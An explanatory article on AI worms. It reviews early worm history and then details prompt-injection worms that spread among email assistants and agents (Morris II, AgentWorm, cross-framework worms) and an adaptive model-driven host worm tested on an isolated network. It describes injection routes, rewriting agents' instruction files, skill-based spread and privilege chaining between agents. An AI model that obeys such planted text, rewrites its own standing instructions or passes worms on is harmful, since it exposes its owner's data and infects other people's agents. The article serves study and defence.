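# AI worms: how to test networks of AI agents safely, and when to disclose what the tests find

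## Worms, AI agents and the first experiments that escaped

A computer worm is a program that runs on its own and spreads working copies of itself from one machine to another. To keep spreading, it must repeatedly find another machine within reach, get into it, and start a copy of itself there. Anything else the worm does on an infected machine, such as encrypting files for ransom, is its payload, and some worms have none. Each move from an infected machine to a new one is a hop, and a copy's generation is the number of hops between it and the start.

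A virus also copies itself, but it cannot run alone. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a virus as code that adds itself to other programs and does nothing until somebody runs one of them. A virus therefore spreads about as fast as people run and share programs, while a worm does not have to wait for them. The usual measure of spread for both is the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infected machine causes. An outbreak dies out if this number stays below one. If it is two, a single infection leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth generation, as long as enough vulnerable machines remain.

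In an AI worm, a language model does some of this work. The model can play two quite different roles, and understanding why requires knowing what an AI agent is.

### AI agents and the two kinds of AI worm

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, sending messages and editing files. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it memory, tools and a sequence of tasks.

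Agents become linked in ordinary ways. For example, two people's assistants arrange a meeting by email, several agents in an office edit the same document, or thousands of users install the same add-on, a package of instructions or code that gives an agent a new skill. Many agents linked like this, often with different owners, make up an agent ecosystem, even if nobody planned it as a network.

A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, and whatever the agent has fetched to carry out that request as one stream of text. A harness can label the fetched text as mere data, but the label is more text in the same stream, and the model may not follow it.

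Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, includes an instruction for any assistant that reads it to end its reply with a joke about penguins. The assistant writes the summary and adds the joke. The stranger did not have to break into any system. This is called prompt injection. An attacker places text where a model will read it as data, and the model follows it as an instruction.

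Many AI assistants can send mail as well as read it, so a planted instruction can tell them to send it on. A prompt worm is an instruction that spreads because each agent that reads it copies it and passes it on. The worm enters an agent through prompt injection, the agent writes the copy, and the agent's contacts become the next targets. Morris II, a research prototype that spread among email assistants, is one example.

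A host worm is a program, directed by a language model, that breaks into a machine, copies itself there and spreads from there to other machines. Older worms carried a fixed list of ways to break in, so closing those few holes stopped them. A language model can examine each machine and work out an attack that suits it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on an isolated network with a worm built largely at the University of Toronto.

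Prompt worms and host worms need different defences. Patching an operating system does little against a prompt worm, which doesn't rely on a flaw in that system. Training a company's AI assistants to ignore stray instructions does not by itself protect its servers from a host worm.

Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded copy, refuse their requests or close their accounts, as it can when a model runs only on its own servers.

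### Terms for testing and telling

Researchers can study such programs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, commands and network addresses the software inside it can use. How well the sandbox protects outside systems depends on how well its rules are written and enforced.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Another program, the hypervisor, controls its access to the real hardware and network. Researchers can connect dozens of virtual machines into a network that exists only inside their own servers, infect it with a worm, and then delete it. A mistake in the hypervisor or the network settings can still let the worm escape.

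Containment is the wider term, covering all the measures that keep a tested system from affecting anything outside the test, including ways to stop it and the people who watch it.

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw during a test first reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The private period gives defenders time to act before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline keeps a vendor from ignoring the report indefinitely. The arrangement assumes that somebody can fix the flaw. Coordinated disclosure matters most for dual-use research, whose results could help attackers as well as defenders. A working worm is a clear example of such a result.

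### Xerox, Cohen and Morris

The first programs called "worms" did useful work. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe building them at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and many sat idle at night. A worm consisted of segments, one per machine. A segment sent a short query to one address after another until a machine replied that it was idle. The segment then requested that this machine restart over the network, and supplied its own program to load. The worm did not break into machines, because an Alto restarted only if the program already running on it accepted the request. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software for writing to disks, so that no worm could damage a colleague's files. Their worms displayed a cartoon of the day, placed wake-up calls by telephone, and tested network connections among as many as 120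 machines.

Shoch and Hupp still lost control of a worm. One night they left a small one running on a few machines, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When somebody restarted one, the worm seized it within moments, loaded its program, crashed the machine and resumed its search. Nobody could tell which computers still held live segments, and some of the machines were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, but they did not establish this. An "ill-formed but very real concern" had led them to prepare a special packet, sent from a separate control program, that ordered every segment to stop. The packet stopped the worm, by which time 100 machines around the building had crashed.

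The worm had escaped Shoch and Hupp's control but had not left Xerox's premises, and a user could still walk up to a dead Alto and use it. Shoch and Hupp learned that a fault in the network could multiply a worm even when its program was working as intended. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and the cable is disconnected in the middle for a while, each segment registers the other as lost and starts a replacement on another machine. When the cable is repaired, there are two worms. Shoch and Hupp added more checks to the segments and wrote a "worm watcher", a monitoring program that could shrink a worm or shut it down when it grew past set limits. After the initial test period, their worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

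*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports no escape, but the administrators stopped the experiments anyway. In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, spent eight hours writing a virus for a shared Unix computer. He hid it in a new program that displayed files graphically and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. His precautions were thorough for the time. He carried out every infection by hand, gave the virus no payload beyond reporting, added traces that would show any spread, encrypted the code, and cleaned the infected files. In each of five trials he gained all rights on the system in under an hour, with an average of under 30 minutes and a fastest time of under five, and even users who knew of the test caught the virus.

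The administrators then banned all further security experiments on that system, including planned logging that could have helped to track viruses. Cohen negotiated for months over tests on other systems and offered to let the staff oversee everything. The facility refused, and its security officer would not read the proposals. Cohen attributed this to fear, and argued that such bans stop only people who ask for permission, which attackers don't do. His argument is reasonable, but he says little about the position of the administrators, who had just learned that one student could take over a machine full of other people's work within hours.

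Cohen did get permission elsewhere by isolating the experiment. In July 1984 he got two weeks on a Univac 1108, a large computer that enforced security levels, with a system disk, a terminal, a printer and accounts reserved for the experiment. In front of about ten people, his virus moved from one security level to a higher one. But a machine without ordinary users cannot show how fast a virus would spread among them. To estimate that, Cohen measured who shared programs with whom on live Unix systems, without releasing a virus on them. A small number of users accounted for most of the sharing, so protecting them would slow a virus greatly. He warned that the measurements could miss some routes, which would make his estimated attack times too long. Researchers on AI worms still have to choose between running a complete attack in a closed network and observing live systems, though they can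 also measure a worm's abilities one at a time.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a complete worm onto the live Internet. He used a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) so that nobody would trace the worm to Cornell. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, describes his aim as demonstrating that network security was inadequate. The worm entered machines through flaws in two common network programs, guessed passwords, and settings that let one machine trust another.

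Morris tried to limit the number of copies on each machine. Before copying itself to a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. An administrator could have defeated the worm by making a machine always report that it already had a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often the check would occur. Seventy positive answers would produce ten extra copies. He expected routine shutdowns every week or two to clear these away, but machines slowed down and crashed long before then.

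Spafford studied the decompiled Morris worm and found no mechanism for halting its spread, whereas the Xerox worm had a stop packet. When Morris saw what was happening, he telephoned a friend at Harvard, who anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm at 3:34 the next morning. The machines and the network were by then so overloaded that the warning took well over 24 hours to get through. Spafford estimated that the worm affected fewer than 5% of the network's roughly 60,000 machines, for at most a few days. The Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with it at between $200 and more than $53,000 per installation. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

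*The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), a memo in the Internet engineers' own series, describes two camps. One believed that the Morris worm had escaped by accident during testing, and the other that its author had released it to shame a complacent community. Both agreed that the motive did not excuse the act. By the court's account, Morris released the worm on purpose but misjudged how fast it would copy, which fits neither view neatly. In January 1989 the Internet Activities Board, which issued policy on the use of the network, called negligence in Internet-wide experiments "both irresponsible and unacceptable".

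Two questions run through current work on AI worms: whether a test can be contained even when the program behaves in a way its author did not foresee, and who should learn of the result. The second was already in dispute within weeks of the Morris worm. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility held that publishing flaws is an effective way to get them corrected, and called the effort to conceal technical descriptions of the worm short-sighted. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Project*, explained how the worm behaved but gave almost no source code, because of concern about the "immune system" of the machines on the Internet. Cohen had been similarly torn a few years earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times article *A University Professor's 'Startling' Experiments Began It All*, he kept some of his ideas from his own department for fear that somebody would use them, and then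 warned of viruses at two security conferences in 1984.

The events of 3 November 1988 lend support to both sides of the argument over disclosure. People at Berkeley and MIT knew early on that a patch to the mail program would not protect a machine by itself, but they did not publicise it. Spafford recounts that more than 12 hours later, staff at Purdue University found that the worm had reinfected patched machines. Keeping quiet plainly did some harm there, and Reynolds credits the circulation of fixes with ending the outbreak. But Reynolds also asks why so many people had known of both program flaws beforehand and the flaws had still not been fixed.

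Nobody had a designated place to send a warning, which was part of the difficulty. Spafford writes that many administrators learned of the worm from newspapers or television. The worm and another break-in later that month led DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to found the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to receive and relay such reports centrally. Its charter covered the Arpanet and the MILnet and left other networks to set up their own teams.

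## Building a complete worm: text that passes from agent to agent

By early 2024, researchers had found several ways to make a single AI assistant obey planted text. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, asked whether an attacker could go on from one assistant to a whole network of them, and built a prompt worm called Morris II to find out. (This is Stav Cohen of the Technion in Israel, not the Fred Cohen who wrote viruses in the 1980s.)

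A worm spreads only if several steps succeed in a row. An agent may ignore the planted text, obey it but garble the copy, or write a perfect copy into a message that no other agent reads. Testing one step therefore can't establish that the whole sequence works. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for testing the whole sequence in *AgentWorm*. Surveys and security standards had already listed the separate weaknesses of AI agents, and Zhang and colleagues present their worm as the first empirical evidence that these combine into a working attack on a widely used platform. They also argue that anybody can find the weaknesses by reading the platform's public code, so silence would "leave defenders uninformed and unprotected" while doing little to hinder a motivated attacker.

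The argument for testing whole chains is good, but these studies only partly do so. Most of their figures describe a single step or a single hop, and researchers have counted and reported few complete chains.

### How a prompt worm survives

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the harness saves it and loads it again. A worm that lives only in the current conversation disappears when the conversation ends. To last longer, its text needs somewhere to wait. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the pattern as three events in a fixed order:

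W(f, t₁) → R(f, t₂) → A(t₃), with t₁ < t₂ < t₃

The agent first writes the attacker's text into a file. Then, possibly days later, the harness loads that file into the model's input. Influenced by the text, the model takes an action with consequences, such as sending a message to another agent. The agent has permission for all three steps, because saving notes, rereading them and sending messages are part of its job.

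Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous for an agent than writing. On an ordinary computer, the usual worry about reading is that somebody will see a secret, but a hostile file can also change what an agent does after reading it.

### Morris II

Morris II spreads among assistants that help people write email. Many of them use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They keep the user's past correspondence in a database, retrieve the emails most similar to the one they have to answer, and give those to the model as background. An attacker's email enters the database like any other. When somebody else writes to the user later, the assistant may retrieve the attacker's email, and the model may then follow the instructions in it.

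The instructions have two functions. One is replication: the model copies the instructions into its reply. The other is the payload, which in the main experiment was a list of the email addresses and phone numbers in the retrieved correspondence. Sending the reply completes the propagation, because the recipient's assistant stores it in turn. Cohen and colleagues express the core of the worm as

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

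where G is the model, x is the worm's text, w and y are the ordinary text on either side of it, and ‖ joins pieces of text together. An ordinary prompt makes a model produce an answer. This one makes it produce the prompt again, ready for the next model.

This version of the worm does not control where the email goes. The private details reach the victim's correspondents but not the attacker, so the attacker can embarrass people but can't collect their data.

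Cohen and colleagues also attacked assistants that choose their next action from the model's output, for example by sorting each message into "reply", "forward" or "spam". They made tiny changes to the picture in a real advertising email that the model had classed as spam, and the model then classed it as one to forward. This worm moves on at once, unlike the RAG worm, which has to wait in the database until a suitable email arrives. But to work out the changes, the attacker needs the parameters of the model, or of one similar enough. Cohen and colleagues tested the attack with LLaVA, an open-weight model that reads images, and found that longer hidden texts worked less often. They did not measure the spread, but reasoned that an assistant that marks a message for forwarding will forward it.

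The first test of the RAG worm's spread used 50 emails from one author's account and two commercial models, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini Pro. The result depended heavily on how many old emails the assistant retrieved. With 5 to 15, Gemini copied the worm and delivered the payload every time the worm was among them, but the assistant retrieved the worm for only 5–10% of incoming messages. With 35 to 50, the assistant retrieved the worm for at least 65% of messages, but Gemini both copied it and delivered the payload at most 30% of the time. The worm spread fastest at 20 to 30 retrieved emails, with a new infection for every two to five emails received. This is fairly strong support for testing the steps together, because a test of copying alone would have put the greatest danger at the small settings, and a test of retrieval alone would have put it at the large ones.

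In a later revision of the study, Cohen and colleagues used the public email archive of Enron, an American energy company. They took 100 emails from each of 20 employees, planted the worm in each employee's database, and had the model Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 emails. When the assistant had 20 emails as background, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts included a working copy of the worm. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote from a subject line alone, because subject lines had less in common with the worm's text, so the assistant retrieved the worm less often.

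*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version for the computer security conference ACM CCS, renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within the first one to three days. To compromise 20 clients at the earlier rate of one email in five, an assistant would have to write to about 100 different people, all with vulnerable assistants of their own.

Cohen and colleagues tested how long the copies last by putting the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passing the worm down each line. The models reproduced both worm and payload more than 90% of the time until the 11th hop. By the 20th, the rate fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on the amount of background. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64% by the 20th hop. However, the researchers placed the worm in the model's input at every hop, so the test measured how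 faithfully models copy the worm but not whether the assistant would have retrieved it. The one-in-five figure includes retrieval but covers only one hop.

The models in these experiments were commercial services, apart from LLaVA, which the researchers ran themselves. They built the email client from public sample code, and in the first version the victims were virtual machines on their laptops. In the chain experiment, the researchers treated each output as the next employee's incoming mail, without sending any email.

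Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the copied instructions and the list of private details are also visible in the draft, so a user who reads it before sending would probably notice them. Many of the details were wrong. When the worm collected only email addresses, the model invented 26% of them when given ten emails as background and 37% when given 100.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one that anyone has seen on public email. It adds that "zero-click", the usual label for this attack, means only that the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link, but the assistant must still store, retrieve and process the hostile email automatically. That is a fair reading, though the exact rates are mainly of historical interest because the models tested are now several generations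 old.

### Prompt Infection: agents in one system

The assistants in Morris II belong to different people, but a single system can also contain several agents that divide up a job. For example, one might read web pages, another might write a program based on what the first found, and a third might run the program. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that a malicious instruction can pass between such agents in their messages to each other. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), this turns a local weakness into a failure of the whole system.

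In the example, an attacker who can only plant text on a web page might reach the agent that runs programs, even though that agent never opens web pages. The agents are designed to act on each other's messages, so a planted instruction looks much like any other message they receive.

Zha and Wang point out that the method is limited because the instruction travels in direct messages and does not persist from one session to the next. In terms of their three events, nothing writes the instruction to a file that the agents will load later. AgentWorm adds this step.

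### AgentWorm: the files that an agent trusts

AgentWorm targets OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines to run a personal agent. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026, by the project's own count. The agent can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages on more than 50 platforms, often in group chats with other people's agents. Its owner can install add-ons, called "skills", from ClawHub, a public marketplace. ClawHub automatically scans packages for malware but does not require human review.

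The agent's standing instructions are in a few plain text files. One, SOUL.md, describes its personality and limits. Another, AGENTS.md, sets out its working procedures, including what to do at the start of each session. OpenClaw loads these files into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before anything else, without checking who wrote them. By default, the agent can also edit the files. If a stranger persuades it to add a paragraph to AGENTS.md, the agent will treat that paragraph as an order from its owner in every later session.

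Zhang and colleagues divide the attack into three stages:

- **Persistence.** An infected agent presents the change to another agent as a routine part of joining the group. The victim writes the worm's text into two places in AGENTS.md: its start-up procedure and its rules for taking part in chats.
- **Execution.** At the next session OpenClaw loads the file, and the agent carries out the payload as part of starting up.
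- **Propagation.** The new chat rule makes the agent include the worm in its ordinary messages, where other agents read it.

In the traces that Zhang and colleagues examined, the victim reasoned that the change was legitimate. They therefore distinguish the attack from a conventional jailbreak, in which an attacker gets a model to drop its safety rules.

The worm can reach a victim by three routes. The infected agent can share a link to a web page, recommend a skill whose set-up steps contain the worm, or send the text directly and ask the victim to adopt it. If the victim hesitates, the infected agent keeps arguing. Zhang and colleagues combined the three routes with three payloads, which collected information about the machine, wasted its computing resources, or fetched new instructions from an address the attacker controlled. They tested each combination 50 times on each of five models,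 for a total of 2,250 trials.

Every trial began with an agent that the researchers had infected by hand. It then had up to three attempts to infect a fresh victim, with up to eight turns of conversation in each, and no person intervened. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the victim's AGENTS.md contained the worm, restarted the agent to see whether the payload ran, and gave it a harmless request in a new chat to see whether its answer included the worm. They counted a trial as a success only if all three happened, as they did in 63% of trials.

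| Model | Web page | Shared skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The 63% propagation rate comes from trials with one victim each, where "propagation" means that the victim sent the worm on. Zhang and colleagues did not check in these trials whether the worm infected a third agent.

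GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted most of the web pages and direct messages but accepted roughly nine in ten of the skills. An agent presumably treats a skill's set-up steps as part of a job it has already taken on, whereas a stranger's message is easier to question. Even Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, accepted more than half of the skills. But Zhang and colleagues list "pre-installed skill packages" among the scripted parts of the test, so the 82% probably doesn't reflect the difficulty of getting an agent to install a stranger's package.

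The worm succeeded much more often when it could try again. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, it succeeded on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. The rate rose from 22% to 40% for Kimi-K2.5, but only from 48% to 56% for GLM-5. A test that gives the attacker a single attempt would make most of these models look safer than they are in a chat where another agent can keep asking.

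Zhang and colleagues' figures show that the payload affected the worm's success with at least some models, although they also claim that success depended entirely on the route. Across all models and routes, the worm succeeded in 69% of trials when it collected information, 62% when it wasted resources and 57% when it fetched new orders. With GLM-5 and direct messages, the gap was much wider, at 62% for collecting information and 16% for fetching orders.

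The best argument for testing the complete worm is that an agent can refuse to run the payload and still pass the worm on. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the worm into its file in 65% of trials but ran the payload in only 48%, because it often refused the command when the command reappeared at start-up. It still sent the worm on in 55%, so some agents spread an infection that had no visible effect on them. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". A researcher who tested only whether the model refuses harmful commands would have counted those trials as successes for the model.

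Infected agents did not recover by themselves. In a separate set of trials, the worm's text was still in AGENTS.md after five restarts in all 90 trials, and the agents ran the payload again on 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

### Why copies decay

Zhang and colleagues tested onward infection in 90 chains, 30 each for skills, web pages and direct messages, and capped each chain at five hops. With skills, the average chain lasted 4.8 hops and each hop succeeded 96% of the time. The figures were 4.1 hops and 86% for web pages, and 3.0 hops and 74% for direct messages.

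The difference comes from what each agent has to pass on. An agent that shares a link or recommends a skill only points to a text stored elsewhere, so the tenth victim would read the same text as the first. With direct messages, the agent has to write the worm out again, and models tend to paraphrase. The worm tells the infected agent to compare the victim's copy with the original and ask for corrections, but the copies changed anyway. An order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions became vaguer. Morris II also decayed, but far more slowly. The two figures are hard to compare because the Morris II chains skipped retrieval and did not require a victim to change its own configuration.

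At a steady 74% per hop, about 22% of direct-message chains would survive five hops (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), compared with about 82% of chains through skills. But each chain follows only one line of descent, and an agent in a busy group chat could pass the worm to several others. If it reached five agents at the 74% rate, it would infect three or four of them on average, so an outbreak can grow even while many of its lines die out. The rate would also fall over time because the copies get weaker with each generation, and five hops are too few to predict where the outbreak would end.

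These are the only trials in the study that follow the worm from victim to victim. They probably used the study's default model, Minimax-M2.5, since Zhang and colleagues name no other for the chains. It was the most compliant of the five models, so the per-hop rates are likely to be near the top of the range across them.

### What was real in the AgentWorm tests

Zhang and colleagues ran an unmodified public release of OpenClaw with its default settings, and the agents really edited files and executed commands. A relay program simulated the chat platforms by carrying messages between the agents, which all ran on one physical machine. The chats had no human members and no other traffic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in a real group the worm's message would compete with many others and somebody might notice it, so they expect the worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often outside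 the laboratory.

The paper calls OpenClaw a "production-scale" platform, referring to its number of users, but the experiments involved only a few agents at a time. The paper's outbreak among 40,000 agents is a calculation based on the measured success rates and an assumed number of contacts for each agent.

Zhang and colleagues say that earlier worms such as Morris II operated in "toy sandboxes" and managed only a single hop. The sandbox criticism is reasonable, since Cohen and colleagues wrote their own email client to test Morris II. But the single-hop criticism is too harsh, because the Morris II study followed copies through 20 hops, though without retrieval.

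Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on Hermes Agent, a separate program from Nous Research, to find out whether the attack depends on OpenClaw. Hermes also loads standing instructions from text files, but unlike OpenClaw, it scans a skill for dangerous patterns before installing it and reads the skill's full text only when the agent needs it, not at every start. A direct copy of the original attack failed, and the scanner blocked the original payloads every time. The researchers then rewrote the worm by hand so that it passed the scanner. The new version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

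The researchers could not test the web page route because they had isolated the test for safety. Pages for an isolated test have to sit on a private network, and Hermes refuses to open private network addresses.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the general design, not in one program. The Hermes result supports this, but it comes from one model and one closely related design. Hermes even includes a tool for migrating OpenClaw agents. The result also suggests that design details matter, because two modest barriers forced the attackers to start again and still lowered their success by about a third.

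### Crossing from one platform to another

On Hermes, people rebuilt the worm for a second platform. Zha and Wang tested whether a worm could spread from one platform to another by itself. They set up three open-source agent frameworks, which they call A, B and C, and connected them to messaging services such as Slack and Telegram. An infected agent on one framework posted a message in a shared channel. An agent on a different framework read the message, saved the text in its own files and later passed it on, without anyone adapting the worm for the new platform.

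A network of many different systems can slow down a host worm, which needs a program that runs on the next machine, but a prompt worm needs only a model that can read the same message. If the result holds up, people who run different agent platforms cannot count on that variety to protect agents that share a channel.

The worm also needed no further messages from people after the attacker's first. Many agents wake on a schedule, read a file of pending tasks and act on it. Zha and Wang targeted these files. An infected agent would wake, load the worm along with its tasks, and post a message that other agents could read. Zha and Wang argue that if agents wake often, the worm could infect a whole connected group within minutes, but they give no timings from their experiments.

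The researchers found the vulnerable files automatically, using a program that maps how data moves through an agent framework's source code. The program traces each file the framework reads to see whether its contents reach the model's input, then ranks the files by where in the input they appear. It found 31 vulnerable files: 11 in framework A, 12 in B and 8 in C. The frameworks load 26 of them as part of the user's request and 5 into the system prompt.

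In all three frameworks, Zha and Wang found that text in the user's request was more dangerous than text in the system prompt, even though models learn to give the system prompt priority. They attribute this to models treating text in the request as something to do now, and text in the system prompt more as background. They also suggest that the request has more influence because it comes last, just before the model answers. But they describe the rates only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown. AgentWorm did very well through the system prompt, so text there is not harmless.

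Automatic search makes the finding more general, since the researchers did not already have to know the frameworks well. It also qualifies the claim that the worm needed no adaptation, because although the worm crossed between platforms unchanged, the program had already examined the source code of all three.

Zha and Wang also tried to reduce the decay that limited AgentWorm's direct messages. They used one model to propose versions of the worm, another to summarise and paraphrase them as a busy agent might, and a third to judge whether the instructions survived. They report that the versions selected this way kept more of their effect than ordinary ones, but again give no figures.

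The worm infected a chain of three agents on each framework, and another chain across different frameworks. Zha and Wang report most of these results as ticks in a table, without the number of attempts. They give a compliance rate of 100% for both models they tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that figure means little without the number of trials. Neither was a leading model by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. The study is good evidence that a worm can cross between platforms, but it provides very little evidence of how often this would happen.

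The frameworks in these tests were real programs, and the researchers owned every agent and account. They deliberately gave the agents different levels of access. In one experiment, an infected agent that could only edit files and send messages got a more powerful agent to run the attacker's commands just by writing to it. In another, an infected agent read its own system prompt and working files and sent them out through an external channel. This worm could therefore send private details outside the group, while Morris II could only spread them among its victims' contacts.

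## Building a complete worm: programs that break into machines

In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It carried prewritten attack code for one flaw in old versions of Windows. A patch had been available for months, and WannaCry could not spread to machines with the patch installed.

Skilled human intruders study a machine, find its flaws and tailor an attack to them, so they don't depend on finished code like this. This work takes time and money for every target, so they mostly reserve it for valuable ones. Attackers have therefore had to choose between tailored attacks on a few machines and ready-made attacks on many.

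Guan and colleagues asked whether a language model could remove that choice. Other researchers had already used AI agents to break into test networks, and Morris II had shown that a prompt can copy itself from one assistant to another. It was still unclear whether one program could work out a new attack for each machine it reached and also install a copy of itself there to continue.

### How the Toronto worm works

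The worm consists of an open-weight model and a harness. Guan and colleagues withheld the model's name and much of the harness to avoid helping anyone rebuild the worm, but they outline its stages.

The worm starts on an infected machine and lists the other machines it can reach and the services they run. It picks one of these machines and uses the model to generate a list of weaknesses that such a machine might have. It tries to use one of them to run commands on the machine, then looks for a way to gain administrator rights if it lacks them. Finally, it transfers its files, installs the software it needs and starts a new copy, which begins the same search from there. Guan and colleagues count a machine as taken over only if the worm gains administrator rights. This is a strict standard, because the worm could often copy itself with fewer rights.

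The worm differs from WannaCry mainly in that it adapts when an attack fails. The harness gives the model the error message and a record of earlier attempts, and the model writes a new plan. After several failures, the worm moves on to another suspected weakness or another machine, so patching a single flaw does not stop it.

The model is small enough to fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that most language models run on. Earlier evaluations had found models of this size too weak for serious attacks. They repeat failed attacks, lose track of passwords they found earlier, and write faulty commands. Guan and colleagues argue that small models mainly lack knowledge, and that a good harness can supply it. Their harness splits the work into small steps and shows the model only what each step requires. It also looks up notes on the weakness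 in question and provides ready-made tools for routine jobs. Guan and colleagues write that a simpler harness "fails rapidly", but they give no figures for the same model without these aids, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes.

The copies also cooperate. Each one reserves a target before attacking it, so that two copies don't attack the same machine. They share any passwords they find, so a password from one machine can be used to get into another.

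Most office computers have no GPU that could run the model. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it is designed to install the model there. Copies on weaker machines, such as a printer or a camera, send their prompts to a machine that can run the model. The victims' machines supply the computing power, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing.

### The test network

Guan and colleagues built an imitation company network called FakeCorp from 33 virtual machines, isolated from the Internet. It had 25 Linux machines, four Windows machines and four small devices. The researchers designated five of the Linux machines as having GPUs.

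The researchers planted at least one weakness on every machine. Some were published flaws in particular programs, including the one WannaCry used. Others were general mistakes, such as default passwords or a web page that passes a visitor's text to the operating system as a command. The intended way into five of the machines was a password reused from elsewhere in the network, so the worm generally had to succeed on one machine before it could enter another. No machine ran antivirus or other defensive software.

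The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time. Every run began with one copy of the worm on one machine. The worm started with no information about the rest of the network, and no one intervened after that.

The worm sometimes edited its own code after copying itself, so its logs were unreliable. After each run, a separate program logged into every machine to look for traces of the worm, and another probe tested whether the worm had gained administrator rights. The results include only what both the logs and these checks supported. The count of weaknesses the worm identified is less certain, because a language model produced it by comparing the worm's written guesses with the list of planted weaknesses.

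The researchers left out one run in which they had accidentally packaged a file of FakeCorp's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the file, shared the passwords among its copies and spread much faster. That run is poor evidence of the worm's skill at finding flaws, but it shows how much one file of passwords can help a worm spread.

### How far the worm spread

On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took over 23.1 machines and started working copies on 20.4 of them. The deepest line of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in only two of the 15 runs.

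The worm exploited 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70% of the network. Guan and colleagues give the figure as 73.8%, as does TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. That figure is probably a share of the 31.3 weaknesses identified, since 23.1 divided by 31.3 is 73.8%. Guan and colleagues also write that 61.8% of the network carried copies of the worm, which is correct for 33 machines. A set-up error made one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the runs, but allowing for that raises the 70% only to about 71%.

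The success rate for single attempts is also unclear. Guan and colleagues report that 44% of exploitation attempts succeeded, but their counts for the individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The 44% may leave out attempts in which the worm never identified the weakness. It identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts, and 44% of 82% is 36%, which is close to 34%.

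Most attempts failed, but the worm still took over most of the network because it kept trying. About four in five attempts on one Linux server failed, yet the worm broke into it nine times over the 15 runs. When one copy stopped attacking a machine, another could try later with a different plan or a newly found password.

Repeated attempts did not help much against the hardest machines. The worm broke into two web servers only once each, after 49 attempts on one and 54 on the other. One of them had the published flaw behind the 2017 data breach at Equifax, the American credit agency, so even a famous flaw can be difficult for this worm to exploit. It succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts against the flaw that WannaCry used. A worm that writes its own attacks can try many more routes, but it may be less reliable on any one route than a program built for it.

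About two thirds of the failed attacks came from faulty code or commands. The worm had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable method, but then made an error such as misplacing a quotation mark or setting up a tool wrongly. In another quarter, it looked for the right kind of weakness but failed to locate it on the machine. Guan and colleagues expect these failures to become less common as small models get better at programming. That seems likely, since avoiding them requires no new strategy.

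Copying worked much more often than breaking in. The worm started a working copy on 88% of the machines it took over. The model had often made mistakes when it installed the software by itself, so Guan and colleagues gave it prewritten tools that package the worm, install what it needs and start it. The model handled the cases where these tools failed, such as when a permission was missing or the machine ran an unusual version of Linux. The 88% therefore measures the model and the tools together. The program is still a worm, because conventional worms also copy themselves with prewritten code.

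The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. Fixed attack code has no such delay and can spread as fast as the network allows. The number of infected machines rose at a roughly steady rate at first, then levelled off as only the difficult machines remained. A defender would have had days to notice this worm, although faster chips and more efficient models would shorten that time.

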